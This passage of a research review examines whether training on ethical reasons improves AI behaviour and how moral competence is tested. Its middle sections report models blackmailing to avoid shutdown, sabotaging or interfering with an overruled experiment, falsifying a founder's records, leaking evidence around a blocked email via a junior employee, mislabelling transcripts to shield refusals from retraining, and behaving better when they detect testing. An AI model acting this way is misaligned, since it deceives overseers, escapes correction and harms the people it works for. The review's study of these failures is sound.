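The advantage of midtraining also depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. With few examples, midtraining made a large difference. With 80,000, it made little difference to Qwen3-32B if the examples included written reasoning, and the model almost stopped misbehaving with or without it. Enough examples with reasons may teach the same lesson as the midtraining documents. But because both versions scored close to zero, the test can't show whether one would behave better in harder cases.

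### Whether the reasons made the difference

In the fine-tuning experiments, Claude learned to predict the explanation token by token, just as it learned to predict the refusal. The experiments therefore compared imitating conduct with imitating conduct and its justification, so they don't show that Claude learned to reason about ethics where other models had only imitated. The result still matters because it means imitation can generalize much further than critics of the method expect if the examples contain the right things. The copying of reasons hardly matters to someone who only needs the agent to be reliable, though it would matter in deciding whether the agent deserves credit.

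Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation Claude gives the user, which is not a record of how it made its decision. They turned off the private reasoning that Claude can do before it answers. After training on advice, a model in the blackmail test listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercion and a violation of privacy, and accepted its shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. The model wrote this before acting, so the text may have influenced the action. But the experiment compared training data and didn't test whether changing the explanation would change the action. A model could learn to explain itself well and to behave well as two separate habits.

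The quality of the data also matters. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Ethical discussion alone was not enough, because the unrewritten answers were also advice on ethical dilemmas, which the model had written under instructions to follow the constitution. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or the general tone, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

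*Conditional misalignment* (2026) separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of the answers it produces. Its experiments concern a different fault, bad behaviour that returns when a prompt contains a certain phrase from training. DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 18.4% of the time after training on answers that another model had written without reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when the other model reasoned first but the researchers deleted its reasoning from the training data, and 3.1% when they left the reasoning in. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on DeepSeek seeing the reasoning. If the same is true of Claude, thinking about ethics may have helped mainly by improving the examples written by the model that produced them.

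The results also fit the idea that Claude learned what kind of character it is. Stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail even though they didn't mention it, and Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done the same. The effect of the AI's name also supports this idea. On this view, ethical explanations work because they are typical of a decent and thoughtful character, and the model does what such a character would do. But the model had not fully adopted the role, because it answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

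A cleaner experiment would keep the actions and answer length the same, but give one model good reasons, another irrelevant reasons, and a third reasons taken from other cases. If the good reasons worked best, and the model given them behaved differently in new cases where they didn't apply, that would be much better evidence that it had learned the reasons themselves.

### How easily later training undoes the effect

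Researchers outside the large AI companies have tested midtraining harder. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which shares out the work by rules that never mention price. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

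When the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the cheese result holds in a larger model and a quite different task. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so interviewing it about its values would not have revealed the change.

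The effect of midtraining also carried over weakly to rules that fine-tuning had left out. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% without it. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced every demonstration of those two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions. Documents that seem to teach principles may therefore work partly by supplying more examples to imitate.

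The effect of midtraining also depended on the method of later training. In a smaller Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. A version that wrote out its reasoning often brought up the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew instead of following it.

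By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of training on the constitution last through reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behaviour that the documents encouraged, while the shipping task rewarded choices that fitted either motive. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Baines and colleagues also cite researchers at OpenAI who found that midtraining's effects tended to disappear once a model was trained to reason. The experiments by Baines and colleagues use one simple invented world and a fictional programming language, mostly with a single training run per condition. Companies may have better methods than those they publish.

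### Failures found in summer 2026

Anthropic says it has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and its managers have overruled it. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent comes to believe that its company has published a misleading safety result. For some of the models, the table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which the model misbehaved.

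| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with it | Altered the founder's records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

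The researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to bring them out in particular models, so the numbers can't be used to rank the models. Still, the Claude models rarely helped with the fraud and never secretly sabotaged the experiment, as one would hope if their training had carried over. But they openly interfered with work that their managers had approved.

The fraud scenario shows how unstable a model's judgement can be, because GPT-5.5 gave the same considerations very different weight in different runs. In one run, it sent the founder's misleading notice to the investors, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and deleted the payment from a file. It stopped only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice, as it should under OpenAI's published rules. In a third, it sent the notice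 but later warned the investors from the founder's laptop, after he had told it to stop.

The most troubling result for the idea of teaching reasons comes from a test in which Claude models judged transcripts of other models. In each transcript, a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with surveillance of citizens, and the judge had to say whether it had complied. The prompt added that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label "compliant" in 85.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. These rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3% when the prompt said that developers would instead use the transcripts labelled "compliant" to train the behaviour out, so the judges were evidently choosing labels for their consequences.

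A stricter definition of compliance brought Mythos Preview's rate down to 6.7%, mostly because the model refused to give a label. Claude's constitution permits such a refusal. But when the researchers kept the looser definition and offered an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the false label 16.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 26.7% of the time. Models from other companies gave false labels less often in the original version, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers had picked transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

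Millière's diagnosis doesn't fit these cases well. The judges often noticed that giving an accurate label conflicted with protecting a refusal they approved of, discussed the conflict in their reasoning, and acted on their conclusion. Their mistake was to let a good cause justify a false statement when they could have declined. Being able to deliberate therefore doesn't ensure good conduct. Training on ethical reasons may even make this kind of failure more likely, if a model learns why an outcome matters better than it learns the limits on what it may do to bring it about. Lynch and colleagues didn't test this, which would require comparing the same model with and without such training.

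Some readers will sympathise with what Claude Opus 4.5 did in the scenario about the misleading safety result. It raised its concern with the team and then with the company's leaders, who reviewed the result and said they were confident in it. After the company had published the result and the evidence had disappeared from a shared drive, the agent tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a frightened junior employee, told her several times that she didn't have to act, and helped her word an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies. The agent had a reason for each step, but together the steps got confidential information out through someone who could lose her job.

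Part of the earlier success may also come from models recognising that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed the activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent being under evaluation, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling that test, so it had more chance than later models to learn what such a test looks like.

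## What tests of moral reasoning show about current models

Researchers distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. For example, a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may have weighed what blackmail would do to him, or it may have learned that assistants in such stories refuse. In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence.

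According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where one member of Haas's group teaches, studies had found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, and some researchers had concluded that models have moral expertise. Haas and colleagues reply that good advice shows performance, but that competence matters more to anyone who wants to rely on a model for decisions such as allocating organ transplants, because competence is likely to be the best evidence that the model will keep performing well at scale.

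### Why a good answer proves little

The roadmap names three difficulties. One is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may produce what looks like moral reasoning without doing any. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to contain. Models have also been trained on the standard test cases and published commentary on them, so a good answer may be memorized.

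Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. Their example involves artificial insemination and a confusing set of family relationships. A similar test might compare two cases. In the first, a man donates sperm because his father is infertile, and a clinic uses it to help his father's wife conceive, with the consent of all three. In the second, the man gets his father's wife pregnant during a secret affair. The child has the same biological parents in both cases, and both descriptions use words common in discussions of incest. A model that copies what people usually write about such families may condemn both in the same terms. A competent model would notice that the first case involves no sex and no deception. It might still object to the donation, but for a reason based on the facts of that case, perhaps that the boy would grow up with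 a brother who is also his biological father.

Moral multidimensionality is the difficulty that many considerations bear on a case and how much each one matters depends on context. For example, lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap proposes test cases whose details can be changed, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model's judgment of the lie should change if a surprise party is added, but not if the day is changed. Testers should also vary the wording and format, since earlier researchers sometimes got opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they asked it as multiple choice or requested a brief reply.

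The remaining difficulty is reasonable moral disagreement, which better questions can't remove. Values differ between cultures and areas of life, so a tester often can't mark an answer wrong just because she disagrees with it. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Several later studies avoid the problem by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, whatever they are.

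"Competence" has a fairly modest meaning here. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack competence if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The tests check for something closer to what Hills calls moral understanding than to the concern that Arpaly says moral credit requires.

### Picking out the facts that matter

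*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored the model's verdicts, and three quarters compared those verdicts with a reference answer. About half asked for a justification. A third tested what the survey calls moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts of a case, but many of these did so only indirectly. Only three studies (4%) tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all of the 69 studies used cases in which the writer had already picked out the relevant facts. A story that mentions only a theft, a sick child and a locked pharmacy leaves the reader little to overlook, and a verb like "steal" makes the moral issue obvious.

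Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this selection flatters the models. They gave six models twelve cases from published research and asked each one to identify the morally relevant features, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and say what else it would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being experts themselves. The researchers turned these comparisons into a score, β, for each model, using the Bradley–Terry model:

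P(A's answer beats B's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

They set the human score at zero, so a model with a β of 0.33 should beat the human answer 58% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers used twelve new cases based on unpublished everyday narratives. They removed morally loaded words and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The table shows the share of comparisons each model would be expected to win against the human answer, calculated from the scores for identifying morally relevant features. A dash means the difference from the human answers was not statistically reliable.

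| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four of the six models beat the human answers on published cases, but none did on the new cases, where three did worse than the human answers. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, so their weakness was mainly in deciding what to reason about. This resembles the failure with Mary's mouldy crisps, where models could state what she knew but often did not use it.

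The models may have done worse in the second experiment because the cases were cluttered, or because they were unfamiliar and the models could no longer rely on remembered commentary. "Worse than humans" is also too harsh, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case. They did this in both experiments, though, so it can't explain the reversal. More worryingly, professional philosophers did no better than other people in the second experiment. Either training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or the people comparing the answers couldn't recognise the benefit.

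A year later, several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Guyot and colleagues had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated each case with irrelevant material added: an emotional story before it, extra details inside it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. A model that picks out the right facts in the plain version should pick out the same ones in the cluttered version, so researchers don't have to decide again which answers are correct.

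To compare two lists, they used another model that turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarities. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the plain and cluttered versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86. With a model of only half a billion parameters, the two versions often scored about as low as unrelated cases, so the method can detect a bad failure.

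The measure would probably miss a smaller change in the features a model lists. Suppose a model lists five features in the plain version but misses one in the cluttered version. If the other four match at 0.86 and the missing one finds only a chance match at 0.61, the average is still 0.81, which Kilov and colleagues count as stable. Yet the missing feature might decide the case. Clutter did change how many features most of the models listed, and the researchers accept that some of these changes could be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to register. They also note that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. Irrelevant text clearly doesn't throw the newer models off completely, but the study does not show that the problem from 2025 has gone away.

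### What a checklist can measure

*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning by pairing 1,000 dilemmas with expert-written rubrics, which list the points a good analysis should cover. A language model checks each answer against the rubrics. Strong models earned only about 60 to 75% of the available marks, which seemed to show that they leave out many of these points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores are largely due to the test's design. The experts had to list everything that might matter, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. The same automatic judge then checked how many of the experts' points each model's rubric contained.

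| Model | Score of the model's written analysis | Human points covered by the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Some combined several demands, such as asking that a proposal be both "suitable and humane". After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria in more general terms and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

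The correction to MoReBench makes a convincing case that the original scores overstated how much the models fail to recognise, since a model that leaves a consideration out of its analysis may still be able to name it. The rewritten criteria are weaker evidence, because a more general criterion is easier to meet even if the original was fair, and because models decided which criteria to loosen.

The small models' scores make it hard to treat the results as a sign of good moral reasoning. A model with 3 billion parameters covered nearly as many of the points humans made as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its written analyses were much worse. Perhaps naming moral considerations is easy for any model trained on so much text. Or perhaps a long list of generalities, such as considering the effects on everyone involved, covers most of the rubric for any dilemma. Researchers could test the second explanation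 by marking each list against the rubric for a different dilemma. If the lists still scored well, the test would be measuring breadth more than attention to the case.

In a sample of 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human rubrics, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only models had included and 2,542 that only people had. Many of the models' extra points concern how to conduct an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. People more often mentioned effects on careers and institutions. The models' longer lists therefore did not always contain more points that were morally relevant to the people in the case.

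Knowing the relevant considerations is necessary for moral reasoning, but a person can list everything that matters about a friend's dilemma and still give terrible advice. Zhu and Lazar think the higher scores also show some ability to weigh considerations. But they concede that a checklist can't establish whether an argument is coherent or whether a model reached its judgement for the right sort of reasons. No human wrote an analysis for comparison, so nobody knows what score a thoughtful person would get.

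### Sounding principled

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages. In the earliest stages, people reason about avoiding punishment and pursuing their own interests. They then reason about meeting other people's expectations and keeping rules, and in the last stages about abstract principles such as universal rights. Kohlberg assigned people to a stage by the reasons they gave when discussing dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

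In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including Heinz's. They asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the answer a moral philosopher would give, then used other language models to assign a Kohlberg stage to each of more than 600 responses. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Only 10% of the models' responses fell into stage 4, where rules and social order matter most, while half of people's do. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, and even a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have picked up the language of mature moral thought without the development that normally leads to it.

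Kohlberg's stages are a poor test of whether models consider the differences between dilemmas. As the researchers acknowledge, developers train models to talk about rights, dignity and harm, and Kohlberg describes the highest stages in the same terms, so a high score partly confirms that the training worked. There is also no reason to expect a language model to pass through the stages of a human childhood. A person who applied the same principles to the Heinz dilemma and to a runaway trolley would also score at the same stage on both. Two answers can share a stage even if they rely on completely different facts, so the steady scores don't show that the models ignored the differences between dilemmas.

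It is also doubtful that Kohlberg's stages measure what produces good judgement in people. van Duijn and colleagues place Kohlberg in the rationalist tradition, which holds that moral judgement comes from deliberation, and contrast this with Haidt's view that intuition usually comes first. If Haidt is right, Kohlberg's interviews mostly ranked people by how well they could justify their judgements afterwards. The study does show, however, that models easily produce lofty moral language, so anyone who takes such language as a sign of competence will conclude that almost every model is competent.

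Kasat and colleagues report a mismatch between reasons and choices in some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. These models gave justifications that sounded like stage 5 or 6 but made choices that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4. They did not argue for one act and then choose the opposite. For example, a model might speak of universal human dignity and then tell Heinz to obey the law. This might be incoherent, or it might reflect the view that respect for everyone's dignity requires equal obedience to the law. An act does not belong to a stage in the way a reason does, since people can obey the law from fear, habit or principle. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The clerk model that quoted its charter and then hired the cheapest crew is a much clearer example of a choice that does not match its justification.

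### Whether the answers fit together

Suppose a model says that wounding civilians is worse than destroying a temple, that destroying a temple is worse than destroying an ally's tank, and that destroying the tank is worse than wounding civilians. It could defend each judgement eloquently, but no ranking of the three harms fits all of its answers. In November 2026 Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for such circles. A model that weighs values by their importance should satisfy the condition

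if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½

where P(x, y) is the probability that it calls x morally worse than y.

The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They wrote out all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for every model. They read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, with the models' written reasoning switched off.

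The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only eight of those did the model make every choice with a probability of at least 90%, and six of the eight came from GPT-5.2. Choices might also vary because a model draws on several rankings, but this explanation fitted only 13 sets. Swapping the order of the two sentences changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. However, when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Studies that report a model's average moral values may therefore describe values that the model never applies in any one set of choices.

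The models' answers fit a ranking far more often than chance would predict. Only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible ways to answer 21 such questions fit a ranking, so random answers would do so in about one set in 400. The models' answers did so in 60% of sets. But a ranking need not have anything to do with morality. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same order, a model that always chose the first sentence would produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the sentences would reverse it. Grok's ranking nearly reversed in this way at one level of severity. Reasoning before answering might also help, as it did with altered false-belief stories, but this test can't show whether it does.

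Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans applied the idea to agents in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026). They argue that one should ask whether an agent's decisions express any stable policy before asking whether it has the right values. Nine models played agents in three scripted situations, each ending in a decision about whether to use a tool. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site is instructed to wait for legal review, but a chemical leak is getting worse. In another, a support agent may recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks what happens to her data, and the agent's instructions favour sending her a link over answering.

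The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. They scored four properties from these runs and some additional ones:

- stability (S): the decision should not depend on the wording;
- monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the agent may change its decision, but shouldn't go back and forth;
- decisiveness (D): the agent should not choose differently each time it meets the same case;
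- Pareto viability (P): when everyone affected wants one option and the people in charge permit it, the agent should take it.

The overall score is their geometric mean,

C = (S × M × D × P)^¼

so a zero on any property makes the whole score zero. The table shows the scores of five of the models. The last column gives the largest change in how often a model took the action when only the wording changed.

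| Model | Chemical leak | Customer data | Upgrade | Largest effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

At one level of seriousness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, a swing of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a swing of more than 50 points in at least one case. No theory of ethics makes the right decision depend on a paraphrase, so this is strong evidence that these models do not reliably respond to the morally relevant facts. It also means that a single test with a single wording is nearly worthless for predicting what an agent will do.

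Results on the other properties were more mixed. Decisions rarely went back and forth as the stakes rose. Claude recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's pension, as someone who cared about her budget would. Decisiveness is a more debatable requirement. If both options are defensible, an agent that chooses each half the time may be unpredictable without being morally incompetent, although two customers in the same position could fairly complain of unequal treatment.

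A model can also score highly by being stubborn. Several models did well on the chemical leak because they made the same choice however bad the leak became, and changed it only when the case was no longer a dilemma. Claude's commitment to openness made it stable and decisive about customer data, but it kept disclosing details after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. Libert and colleagues accept that training models to raise this score might make them rigid. They also suggest that current agents may not be the kind of thing that can have values in line with anyone's, but three scripted decisions are too little evidence for that claim. The study also didn't test any of the strongest models of late 2026.

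### What changes between one case and the next

Moral competence means responding to the right considerations, so the value of a test depends on what its designers vary. The studies varied different things, and their results are evidence about different abilities.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | familiar or new cases, amount of irrelevant detail | reasoning: picking out and weighing considerations |
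| Zhu and Lazar | the models' task, the wording of the rubrics | reasoning: knowing which considerations exist |
| Kasat and colleagues | the dilemma, the style of prompt | the style of justifications, and loosely their fit with choices |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | irrelevant text | consistency in picking out considerations |
| Wasson and colleagues | the pair of wrongs, their severity and order | consistency of judgements |
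| Libert and colleagues | wording, stakes, people's wishes and permissions | consistency, and conduct in a simulation |

The optimistic and pessimistic results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can identify nearly every consideration a philosopher would list and still change which one it favours when the wording changes. Only the study by Libert and colleagues had models act, and it was limited to a single scripted decision. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly. The simulated frauds and sabotage in the summer of 2026 are better evidence of how models behave, though they reveal less about how a model reached its decision.

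None of the six studies varies only what a person believes or intends, as the stories about Grace and the white powder do. Libert and colleagues come closest, because in some versions a customer says what she would prefer or a manager gives permission, but the agent is told these things and doesn't have to infer them. The SimpleToM stories do require a model to infer what somebody doesn't know before judging them, and even GPT-5 did badly at that. Since people's judgements of Grace depended heavily on what she believed, a test of moral reasoning that leaves beliefs out may miss much of what people respond to.

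Researchers could easily write cases in which a model must infer what someone believes before judging them. In one such case, a caretaker locks a sports hall for the night with a boy still inside. In one version, the sign-out sheet she has just read shows that everybody has left. In the other, the sheet has no tick beside the boy's name. The story never mentions what she believes, and the boy spends the same cold night in the hall in both versions. A competent judge should blame her more in the second version, and the colour of the sheet should make no difference. Researchers could bury the line about the sheet among details of the evening's basketball match, reword it, and check whether the model's reasons mention it. They could then give the same model control of the building's doors and the same sheet. If it blamed the caretaker for ignoring the missing tick but then locked the hall without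 checking for the boy, its conduct would be inconsistent with its judgement.
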